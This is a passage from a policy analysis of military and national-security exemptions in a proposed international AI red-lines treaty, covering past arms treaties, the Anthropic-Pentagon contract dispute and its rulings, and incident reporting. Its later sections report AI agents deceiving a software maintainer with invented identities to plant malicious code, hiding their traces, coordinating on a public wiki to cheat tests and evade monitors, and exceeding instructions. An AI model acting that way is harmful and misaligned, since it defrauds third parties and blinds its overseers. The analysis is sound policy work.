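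Ukraine couldn't leave the treaty, because a withdrawal doesn't take effect while the departing state is at war. In July 2025 it announced that it was "suspending" the treaty instead. The other members replied that the treaty doesn't allow suspension.

A clause allowing mines on a threatened border might have kept all six countries in the treaty, but it would also have let them lay mines where they most want them. Their remaining duties to clear old mines and not to sell new ones would have had some value, but the ban itself would have done little to restrict them.

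### Military fuel at Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of rich countries. The American delegation included Pentagon officials who worried that the limits would restrict training and operations, and it won two concessions. Countries would not count emissions from joint military operations under the UN Charter, or from fuel for international flights and voyages, civilian or military. Article 2(2) of the *Kyoto Protocol* leaves that fuel to the UN's aviation and shipping agencies. Emissions from bases and from training at home still counted.

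The chief American negotiator, Stuart Eizenstat, told the Senate in 1998 that the Pentagon had got everything it asked for at Kyoto. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. In July 1997, months before the deal, the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy or that set no limits for developing countries. President Bush gave much the same reasons when he rejected the protocol in 2001. The concessions on military fuel did not address either objection.

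Military exemptions in climate treaties made it harder to find out how much armed forces emit. Many governments publish incomplete figures for military fuel or mix them with civilian ones, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 largely leaves them free to continue. Scientists for Global Responsibility and the Conflict and Environment Observatory, two British groups, estimated in 2022 that armed forces and their suppliers cause about 5.5 percent of the world's emissions, with a range of 3.3 to 7 percent. Even the range is uncertain, because they had to extrapolate from the few countries with usable data. The political scientist Neta Crawford put the Pentagon's own emissions in 2017 at 59 million tonnes, more than Sweden's.

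### Whether exemptions won members

| Treaty | Coverage of armed forces | Did the United States, Russia and China join? | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Full, with listed permitted purposes | All three | Declared stocks destroyed; Syria cheated and several states accuse Russia |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Full, without inspections | All three | Vast secret Soviet programme |
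| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Five states may keep nuclear weapons; others may take submarine fuel out of inspection | All three, China only in 1992 | Little to comply with for the three, apart from the duty to negotiate disarmament |
| Mine Ban Treaty | Full | None | Five members left in 2025 and 2026; Ukraine "suspended" it |
| Kyoto Protocol | Some military fuel left out | Russia and China, but not the United States | Russia met its target easily; China had none |

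Military powers joined two treaties that fully covered their forces but stayed out of a third such treaty. They also joined one that exempted their most important weapons, but the most powerful of them stayed out of one that exempted some of its fuel. An exemption was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for them to join. We can't tell from these cases how much an exemption improves the odds, which a negotiator would want to know.

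Five treaties are too few to show whether military powers need exemptions before they will join, especially when the five make a good contrast. The cluster munitions treaty of 2008 and the nuclear weapons ban of 2017 both cover armed forces fully, and none of the three powers has joined either. If they replaced the chemical and biological treaties in the table, exemptions would look close to essential. Including the ban on blinding lasers, which all three powers joined, would make exemptions look less necessary. Even a complete list would leave out treaties that nobody proposed because a military power was certain to refuse.

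The NPT also shows that an exemption can discourage states from joining a treaty. France and China did not join until 1992, although the treaty had allowed them to keep their nuclear weapons from the start. India has never joined, and one of its main objections is that the treaty lets only five countries have nuclear weapons. An AI treaty that exempted only the armed forces of the leading powers would invite the same objection.

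The differences in the table have more to do with whether a government still wanted the weapon than with exemptions. The United States gave up biological weapons three years before the treaty against them. In 1985 Congress ordered the destruction of most of the American chemical stockpile, eight years before the chemical treaty opened for signature. American negotiators at one stage wanted to keep two percent of the stocks until every state capable of making chemical weapons had joined, which would have been a temporary exemption. President George H. W. Bush dropped the demand in May 1991, soon after an American-led coalition had defeated a chemically armed Iraq without using such weapons. But the nuclear powers valued their nuclear weapons and kept them, and the United States valued its mines in Korea.

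The withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty are the best evidence for this explanation, because the treaty's wording stayed the same while the danger from Russia grew. Finland accepted a full ban in 2012 and withdrew 14 years later. But the explanation doesn't fit every treaty. The Soviet Union badly wanted biological weapons and still signed a treaty against them, presumably because nobody could check whether it complied. At Kyoto, the American objections were about the economy and China and India, so what the Pentagon wanted hardly mattered.

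Governments gave up chemical and biological weapons after decades of experience with them, when they had other weapons they preferred. Armed forces have no comparable experience with frontier models, and many expect the models to become more useful every year. A government that can't yet tell what it would be giving up has good reason to ask for an exemption, even from a ban it might later have accepted.

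Exemptions can also turn out to be more harmful than they first seem. Paragraph 14 went unused for half a century before it became the legal basis for moving tonnes of weapons-grade uranium to a country without nuclear weapons. The United States asked for the Kyoto concessions and then rejected the protocol, but the concessions stayed in force for every other country. An AI treaty could guard against this by making an exemption lapse if the state that demanded it hasn't ratified by a fixed date.

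## Whether military and civilian AI development can be separated

The Chemical Weapons Convention can allow rocket fuel and forbid nerve agents because they are different substances. A national security exemption from AI red lines needs a similar difference between military AI and other AI. There is hardly any such difference for frontier models, because American forces get them from laboratories that also sell to banks. Some weapons run on specialised AI that has no civilian buyers, and that AI is much easier to exempt.

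### How armed forces get frontier models

In June and July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. It had already begun using Anthropic's Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The American military has also confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict with Iran and said that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

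The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in Anthropic's later lawsuit against the Pentagon, describes how these sales work. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic protects commercial Claude in three ways. It trains the model to follow human values, runs software that monitors for harmful use and can sometimes intervene, and requires customers to accept a usage policy. Claude Gov has only some of these protections. Its monitoring software gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the software can't stop the model. By January 2026 its usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection.

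Once Anthropic has delivered a Claude model to the Pentagon, the Pentagon controls its own copy, and Anthropic can't read the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. Anthropic can't patch Claude like ordinary software, so the Pentagon depends on Anthropic to train each replacement.

Anthropic's Mythos model resembles the invented cyber model from earlier sections. In April 2026 the company announced a project to use it for defensive cybersecurity. The National Security Agency (NSA) began deploying it at about the same time, according to news reports cited by the judge. The NSA both protects American government networks and breaks into foreign ones.

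The evidence on China is thinner and older. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists ChatBIT, a system from China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), as being at the demonstration stage by 2024. Its developers built it on Llama, a model whose weights (the numbers that training produces) the American company Meta had published under terms that ruled out military use. The American firm Scale AI adapted a later version of Llama for US forces, with Meta's approval. Two rival militaries thus used the same family of civilian models. This doesn't show how the PLA gets its best models today, but it makes a clean separation between military and civilian AI development in China seem unlikely.

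### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In autumn 2025 Anthropic discussed with the Pentagon putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, both of which had been in its terms from the start.

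Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't safe for surveillance or autonomous warfare. He argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its users intended. Anthropic also thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous warfare, where mistakes could have grave consequences. On 9 January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth made the Pentagon's demand general policy by ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

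Judge Rita Lin's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, issued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, summarised the Pentagon's view that the department, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do. Thayer (2026) defends this view in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump. Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but objects to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. As an example, Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, recalled Anthropic proposing in December that the department call it in real time whenever it needed an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, a commander would understandably object.

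Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of sensitive systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats conflict, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

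Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. A day later Michael emailed Amodei that "I think we are very close here", referring to the latest contract draft.

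The effects also reached the civilian market. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about the company, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in work for the Food and Drug Administration.

Other laboratories accepted the Pentagon's approach. Hegseth had told Amodei that other suppliers never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. According to OpenAI, its contract permits all lawful purposes and forbids using its AI to direct autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy, including Directive 3000.09, already requires human control. The Pentagon could therefore loosen that limit by rewriting the directive. The deal also reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in an internal memo.

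### The court rulings

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. The results were opposite.

Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the government's measures against Anthropic on 26 March and ruled for the company on nearly all its claims on 27 August. The law in the case concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do this. The Pentagon had first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, then argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. Lin concluded that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, and added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

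The appeals court in Washington refused on 8 April to suspend the designation. The judges were reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at a hearing in May, the government's lawyer spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines" from Anthropic. Anthropic's lawyer replied that a department that distrusts a model can stop buying it.

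The appeals court ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing work that the Pentagon considered authorised, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. One known case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model.

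CCIA, a trade association that backed Anthropic in court, explains the ruling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The majority read the 2018 law as covering "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so the government didn't have to prove a hostile motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had aimed the law at deliberate, deceptive sabotage. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk once it is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the department finds unreasonable.

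Both rulings stand for now. The Pentagon may keep removing Claude and may bar contractors from using it in defence work. In April the trade publication MeriTalk described a similar position, in which contractors could still use Claude outside defence work. Even so, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

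On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not yet decided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

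### Contracts as the last limit

American law restricts domestic surveillance, and Defense Department Directive 3000.09 sets conditions for autonomous weapons, but Anthropic's terms barred some uses that neither of them prohibits. The contract was the main limit on those uses, and the government tried to remove it by threatening the company.

The contract was a weak limit even before the dispute, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and couldn't see whether the Pentagon was complying. A supplier has more leverage if its model is much better than its competitors', which may be why officials kept discussing Mythos with Anthropic after declaring the company a risk.

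A military exemption in a red lines treaty would weaken such contracts further. Suppose a treaty bans mass surveillance by AI but exempts national security. A contract for "any lawful use" would then let an intelligence agency use the model for mass surveillance, unless another law forbade it. If the treaty bound the agency and national law gave effect to it, the surveillance would be unlawful, and the supplier could refuse it under the same clause without adding terms of its own.

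Even the EU's AI Act would not have supported Anthropic's two limits in its dispute with the Pentagon, since the Act exempts purely military and national security uses. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, thinks the dispute could not have happened this way in Europe, which may be true of the government's methods.

### Shared and separable steps

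Laboratories use the same early development work for all their customers. Research is the hardest part to divide, because a method that helps a model work through a long task will help it repair a bank's software or move through an enemy's network. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that many military systems rely on models and tools from civilian research, often without the researchers' knowledge. A laboratory can assign staff with security clearances to military work, but the people who train its main model serve both military and civilian customers.

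Chips can also switch easily between civilian and military work. A data centre can finish training a commercial model one week and start adapting a military version the next, using the same hardware. Armed forces can run models on separate chips in classified networks, but this doesn't separate the earlier training of those models from civilian development.

The main training run produces a base model, which developers can adapt to many tasks. Each adapted copy inherits the base model's general abilities through its weights. In *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (2024), Shoker, Reddie and two colleagues (two of the four worked at OpenAI) observed that such models could already summarise intelligence, identify targets and label satellite images, tasks that had once needed specialised models. They also warned that possessing a model doesn't reveal what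 its owner intends to do with it.

Separation becomes practical at fine-tuning, when a developer trains a copy of the base model further for a particular job, usually with far less computation than the original training took. The developer can fine-tune a copy on military material, make it refuse fewer requests and store it apart from the commercial version. The monitoring software, usage policy, testing and network can also be separate, as they largely are for Claude Gov.

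Even a separate copy keeps much of what the laboratory put into the base model, including mistakes and unwanted behaviour. This was part of the Pentagon's complaint. Michael wrote that it would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Lin replied that the department tests every model before use and hadn't explained why those tests weren't enough. But tests can't establish everything a model might do. An army that wants to be sure of the choices built into its base model would have to train its own, and few could afford to train a competitive one.

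### Purpose-built weapons

Some military AI is developed separately from civilian AI. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the late 1980s, finds enemy radars and crashes into them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe its tracking functions as simple and predictable. The drone's maker can develop, test and store the guidance software without involving any civilian customer.

Newer drones can use narrow AI that is separate from frontier models. Russia's Lancet, which has been widely used in Ukraine, reportedly uses AI to choose targets. Ukraine has its own AI-equipped quadcopter, the Saker Scout. A small image-recognition model trained on pictures of tanks and loaded onto a drone could find tanks, but it couldn't write software or plan a cyberattack. Exempting such a model from a treaty on frontier models would leave the rules for commercial laboratories intact.

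However, the separation applies mainly to the finished weapon. The engineer who built it may well have started from a published civilian model and bought a civilian chip. Software for commanding drones is also harder to separate than the drones themselves. Scale AI's version of Llama is for command, targeting and writing reports, so an officer could use a general-purpose model to decide where to send a drone that has only very simple guidance.

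A model that finds tanks could break a red line on autonomous killing, but it couldn't copy itself across the internet or help design a pathogen. So the systems that are easiest to exempt cleanly mostly lack the capabilities that worry people about frontier AI.

### Which exemption works at each step

A national security exemption is workable if outsiders can tell what it covers and it doesn't also exempt civilian work. Whether military and civilian work can be separated well enough to meet these conditions changes as a model moves from research to use.

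| Step | By purpose | By actor | By system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and staff | No, the results serve every use | Only for research inside armed forces | No, there is no finished product |
| Chips and data centres | No, the use can change quickly | Only for sites that armed forces run themselves | No, the same chips serve everyone |
| Training the base model | No, unless it has only military customers | Only for armed forces' own models | No, unless the model is never sold to civilians |
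| Fine-tuning and safeguards | Yes, for a version with only military customers | Only if the clause names suppliers, which makes it too broad | Yes, for a named version kept apart |
| Deployment and use | Yes, if someone can check the purpose | Yes, but it also covers routine office work | Yes, while the version stays in military hands |
| Purpose-built weapons | Yes | Only if armed forces build them | Yes |

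If drafters extend an exemption for national security agencies to their commercial suppliers, it will cover the main training run, which produces models for civilian customers such as banks as well as for the military. A treaty that limits training therefore has to bind commercial laboratories regardless of who their customers are. Governments that insist on exempt training would need to do it themselves, in separate facilities.

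Exempting individual systems works best for a version of a model fine-tuned for military use, but only while its use remains military. That can change quickly. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025, and by August Anthropic had agreed to supply it to civilian agencies, Congress and the courts. With that civilian use, it would no longer meet the EU AI Act's test of serving "exclusively" military or security purposes. A treaty could use the same test.

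For deployment, an exemption based on purpose is the most precise, because it can exempt a ministry's intelligence work while leaving its hiring software subject to the rules. It also depends most on the ministry being honest about what it uses each system for.

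## What a military exemption would leave uncovered

Exempting armed forces from a red lines treaty would weaken some lines far more than others. A rule about who may launch nuclear weapons would cover almost nothing. A rule against models that copy themselves would still bind the companies that build almost all such models today, but a model that escaped from an exempt laboratory would do just as much harm as one that escaped from a company. Companies and ministries may also move forbidden work under the exemption, which would weaken the treaty further.

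### What each exemption leaves forbidden

Suppose a treaty contains seven of the proposed red lines and one of three blanket exemptions. A purpose clause exempts work done solely for defence or national security, an actor clause exempts armed forces and intelligence services but not their suppliers, and a system clause exempts products on a state's military register. The table shows what the treaty would still forbid under each exemption.

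| Red line | Exemption by purpose | Exemption by actor | Exemption by system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control and self-replication | Systems with any civilian use | Any company's system, including a defence supplier's | Any unregistered system |
| Unauthorised self-improvement | Work with any civilian use | All such work by companies | Any new version not yet on the register |
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Civilian models that give such help | Any company's model that does | Any unregistered model that does |
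| Offensive cyber operations | Attacks for crime or profit | Attack models that companies build or run, even for a ministry | Attacks with unregistered tools |
| Nuclear command | Nothing | Almost nothing | Reliance on unregistered AI, such as a commercial chatbot |
| Autonomous weapons | Use by criminals and in ordinary policing | Use by police, private guards and mercenaries | Improvised weapons that nobody has registered |
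| Mass surveillance | Surveillance for commerce or ordinary policing | Surveillance by police and companies, even on an intelligence agency's behalf | Surveillance with unregistered commercial tools |

The actor clause keeps most of the rules on frontier models in force because every company must still follow them, at least until ministries get the clause extended to their suppliers.

Under the purpose clause, a model trained for defence is exempt while the ministry controls it. If the model escapes and starts copying itself between other people's servers, it no longer serves anyone's defence, so the ban arguably applies. The ban may then help to settle who pays for the damage, but the exemption will already have allowed the ministry to build the model.

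The system clause is strict about self-improvement because the register lists specific products. If a registered model builds a more capable successor, the successor is forbidden until an official adds it to the register. A state could get around this restriction by registering a model "and all later versions", so drafters would need to prohibit such entries.

For cyber operations, laboratories already make products that a register could name. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI was offering vetted network defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of its GPT-5.6 Sol model with looser limits on cyber work. A state could register such a version without exempting the ordinary one. But the vetted users include companies, so the clause would have to exempt only the ministry's copies.

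Under the actor clause, the rule on nuclear command might survive in one narrow case. The US president, who decides whether to use nuclear weapons, is a civilian, so a clause that exempts only armed forces might still forbid the president to hand that decision to a machine. The government would answer that the president is also commander-in-chief. Drafters who want to keep the rule should say so explicitly.

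The actor clause would still bind a company that runs face recognition for an intelligence agency, whereas the purpose clause would exempt it, as the EU's AI Act does. But the actor clause would let the agency itself watch anyone for any reason, even because a minister wanted information about a rival.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions would still bind armed forces that an AI treaty exempted. A general who uses an AI model to design a nerve agent for use in war breaks the chemical convention just as if a chemist had designed it. Both conventions also forbid their members to help other states acquire the weapons.

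For this reason, some experts would build on these treaties instead of writing new ones. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises a closed meeting of 76 experts in London in December 2025. Several of them wanted to base AI limits on the two conventions and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and to have international courts interpret the old prohibitions as covering AI. They feared that a newly negotiated treaty might be weaker.

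The conventions cover weapons and the purposes for which people hold dangerous materials, but not what a model is able to do. Suppose a defence laboratory trains a model on pathogen data to design vaccines, which both conventions permit as protective work. The same model might also be able to design a pathogen that defeats those vaccines, and the laboratory would break neither convention by keeping it. Anyone who stole the model could then use it to cause harm. A red line on capability would address this danger, but a military exemption would exclude the laboratories that can most easily justify building such models.

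An exempt laboratory might also undo a civilian developer's precautions. Developers of open-weight protein models, which anyone can download, can leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that this works well, but that the protection may not survive fine-tuning. A defence laboratory could perhaps train the missing knowledge back in. If it described the work as protective, outsiders would have trouble proving otherwise, because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors.

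The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty covers even less of the gap, because any of the five nuclear powers it recognises could use a model to help design a better warhead without breaching the treaty's ban on acquiring nuclear weapons.

### Uses that are military by nature

If an exemption removed the rules on nuclear command and military autonomous weapons, the law of war would still apply to attacks. The promises that American and Chinese presidents made in Lima and Shenzhen would also remain, though their value is uncertain.

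The nuclear danger also extends beyond the launch decision. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, in a book chapter on military AI and global catastrophe, set out six ways AI could raise the risk of escalation. These include using AI against nuclear weapons and their command systems as well as inside them. The experts who met in London worried that faster analysis would leave leaders too little time for human oversight to mean anything, and that outsiders couldn't tell whether an officer had weighed a machine's advice or merely approved it. A rule on launch authority would leave much of this uncovered, even if the treaty applied to every army.

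A treaty that exempted armies could still do some good on autonomous weapons if it covered their use in law enforcement and their spread to armed groups. Bruun and colleagues report that many states welcomed the chance to consider both subjects when they discussed these weapons in New York in May 2025. The Geneva talks concentrate on the law of war and largely leave out both.

An AI treaty is an awkward way to regulate weapons. The ICRC points out that some autonomous weapons contain no AI. Air-defence systems, for example, generally run on simple rules. Conversely, AI that recommends targets to an officer isn't an autonomous weapon if the officer makes the decision. If a separate agreement covered weapons, leaving them out of an AI treaty would therefore do fairly little harm, but no such agreement exists yet.

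### Accidents

The damage an accident causes depends little on why the system was built. AISI's accident in July 2026 is a useful guide to what might happen in a military laboratory, because AISI is part of a government and was testing models' ability to attack networks.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which AI agents tried to solve a challenge on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

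In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, then invented identities to press one of them into approving the code. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

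AISI found no evidence of real-world harm and urges caution in interpreting the results. The agents didn't break out of their test environment. In some runs, a faulty prompt led an agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge by permitted means, although agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. It is also unclear when the agents understood that their targets were real.

A military laboratory could avoid some of this by keeping its tests off the internet, and AISI has since tightened its own controls. But a cyber unit eventually has to connect its model to foreign networks, with fewer safeguards than the public gets and with orders to break in. It also wants a model that persists and deceives. The same conditions and habits caused the trouble at AISI, where an agent attacked a person's project even though the purpose of the work was to find dangers before the public met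 them.

The models are also becoming much better at breaking in. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described tests on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra got in on all 12 attempts, and its median time and cost were 15.4 hours and $168 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). Its fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July incident, failed every time.

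The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. AISI had also turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer can do. That last caveat is much less reassuring about armed forces, because a ministry that wants a cyber weapon will ask for the safeguards to be removed.

OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber abilities as "Critical", its term for a model that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a broad goal. Such a model arguably already crosses the IDAIS line on cyberattacks, even if no one uses it. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* gives the narrower example of "uncontrolled release", which a ministry could avoid by keeping the model to itself.

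In September AISI also found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without authorization more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Greater ability doesn't by itself make accidents more likely, but OpenAI's models, at least, have become both more able to do damage and more likely to exceed their instructions.

### Whether a military laboratory would have to report an accident

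AISI published its findings within weeks, told the software platform GitHub before publishing, and contacted others the agents had affected. Its report cites no law that required this.

OpenAI was slower to disclose an incident of its own. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the company's agents used a little-visited programming wiki as a message board for about two months. They made more than 15,000 edits, sharing tips on cheating in OpenAI's tests and hiding from human monitors. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes a company statement that the AI community had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

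No American law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within two days for the most serious ones. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI.

If the July incident had happened in a defence ministry's cyber unit, and the ministry had trained the model itself and never sold it, the EU duty would probably not apply. If the ministry had bought the model from a laboratory, the duty would fall on the laboratory, which might know no more about the incident than Anthropic knows about the Pentagon's use of Claude.

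California's SB 53 is the closest American equivalent. It requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Loss of control counts if it causes injury or major property damage, but the July incident caused neither. An incident can also count if a model deliberately evades its developer's safeguards. The public may never see the reports, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

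California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) also contains a security exemption of sorts, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government." A California State Assembly analysis lists this among the exemptions that legislators added by amendment. The wording more clearly covers a lawful Pentagon cyberattack than an accident. Testing a model is lawful, but it is hard to call the model's unplanned attack on a stranger's software a lawful activity of the government. Even so, a state would struggle in practice to make a federal laboratory report anything.

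Outsiders might still notice an incident. Independent researchers called the Nightingale collective pieced together the wiki incident from public edits, helped by account names, roughly half of which referred to OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that they then found more websites that agents had used without permission. Military agents on the open internet would leave traces too, but a competent cyber unit disguises where its traffic comes from. An accident on a closed military network would leave nothing for outsiders to find. It would also be missing from public records such as the OECD's incident monitor, whose entry *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) draws on a press article.

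None of these rules would clearly oblige a military laboratory to tell the public about an accident like AISI's. The laboratory might have to inform its superiors or a parliamentary committee in secret. That could lead it to correct its own mistakes, but other laboratories would learn nothing from them, and AISI published its account partly so that others could learn. A foreign victim would be in a worse position, because malicious code from another country's cyber command looks like an attack, and the published terms of the US-Chinese incident channel don't oblige either government to admit an error.

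For now, military and commercial laboratories differ less than it may seem, since American companies also have few duties to report failures. A treaty that required companies to report failures but exempted armed forces would widen the difference. Drafters could reduce the problem by requiring military laboratories to report failures in confidence. A report could describe what the model did and which safeguard failed without naming the network the model was meant to attack.

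### Relabelling civilian work

A company or government may also move a civilian project under a security exemption to escape a rule. The experts who met in London expected this, and thought governments and frontier companies were likely to cite national security, particularly the race with China, to argue that "superficial human oversight is sufficient". The summary of the meeting gives no actual case of this.

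Governments have applied security labels too broadly in other fields, as with Pegasus spyware and the American steel tariffs, and the Soviet Union did the reverse by hiding weapons work in a nominally civilian organisation. These cases show that governments will misdescribe an activity when doing so helps them. None involves a developer moving an AI model under an exemption, and developers have had little reason to do that because few binding limits on frontier models exist.

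If a treaty did ban some kinds of training, the method of relabelling would depend on the exemption:

- **By purpose:** A laboratory could get a defence ministry to pay for the forbidden model. If the clause covers only models with an exclusively military purpose, the laboratory couldn't sell that model to civilians. But it could train a second model on the first one's answers, a technique known as distillation, and sell the second.
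- **By actor:** The ministry would have to take over the work, for example by hiring the researchers and leasing their data centre. This is expensive and hard to hide, since a whole research team would change employer.
- **By system:** An official would only have to add the model to the military register. The laboratory could carry on as before.

Distillation seems the most worrying of these routes, because much of the forbidden ability could reach the civilian market without anyone violating the wording of the exemption. Drafters could close this route by applying the treaty's limits to any civilian model built from an exempt model or trained on its output. They would still need a way to find out where a model's training data came from.

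### The reach of a rule on companies alone

Supporters of an exemption can reply that a rule covering only commercial laboratories would still reach most frontier development. The evidence above supports this. AISI is a government body, but the models that misbehaved in its tests came from Anthropic and OpenAI, as did the models in its December results. The Pentagon buys from the same small group of companies. A treaty that stopped those companies from training a dangerous model would also keep it from AISI, the National Security Agency and everyone else, even if all government bodies were exempt. Scher and colleagues also doubt that large secret state facilities exist yet.

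This reply is good on training but weaker on what happens afterwards, because an exempt ministry could take a model that a company had lawfully trained and remove its safeguards.

The reply would also stop being true if a major government built its own training centre or took over a commercial laboratory, or if drafters extended the exemption to suppliers.

Cheap, capable open-weight models would also weaken a treaty with a military exemption. In 2026 AISI found that the best of them performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November 2026, so if the gap held, a ministry could download an open model as capable between March and June 2027 and adapt it in secret. AISI warns that the figure doesn't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps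 in ability. A treaty could forbid companies to publish such models, but nobody could recall the ones already online.

A successful treaty would also undermine the argument that a military exemption is acceptable because companies now do nearly all the work. Companies lead today partly because they are free to build whatever they can pay for. If they had to stop at a fixed level of capability, a military laboratory two years behind could catch up in two years by advancing at the companies' previous pace. After that, the most capable models would all be exempt. Drafters who still accept the exemption could make it lapse once a state's own laboratories pass a set amount of computing power, but someone would have to count the laboratories' chips.

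## Whether limits on military developers can be checked

A treaty that covers an army's AI is of little use to a rival that can't tell whether the army is obeying it. The rival would want to know where the army keeps its advanced chips, what models it trains on them, and how it uses the finished models. Inspectors inside a data centre could learn a good deal about the chips and training. Outsiders could probably find a very large secret site but might easily miss a smaller one. They would also have almost no way of seeing how anyone used a finished model.

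### What an outsider could detect at a secret site

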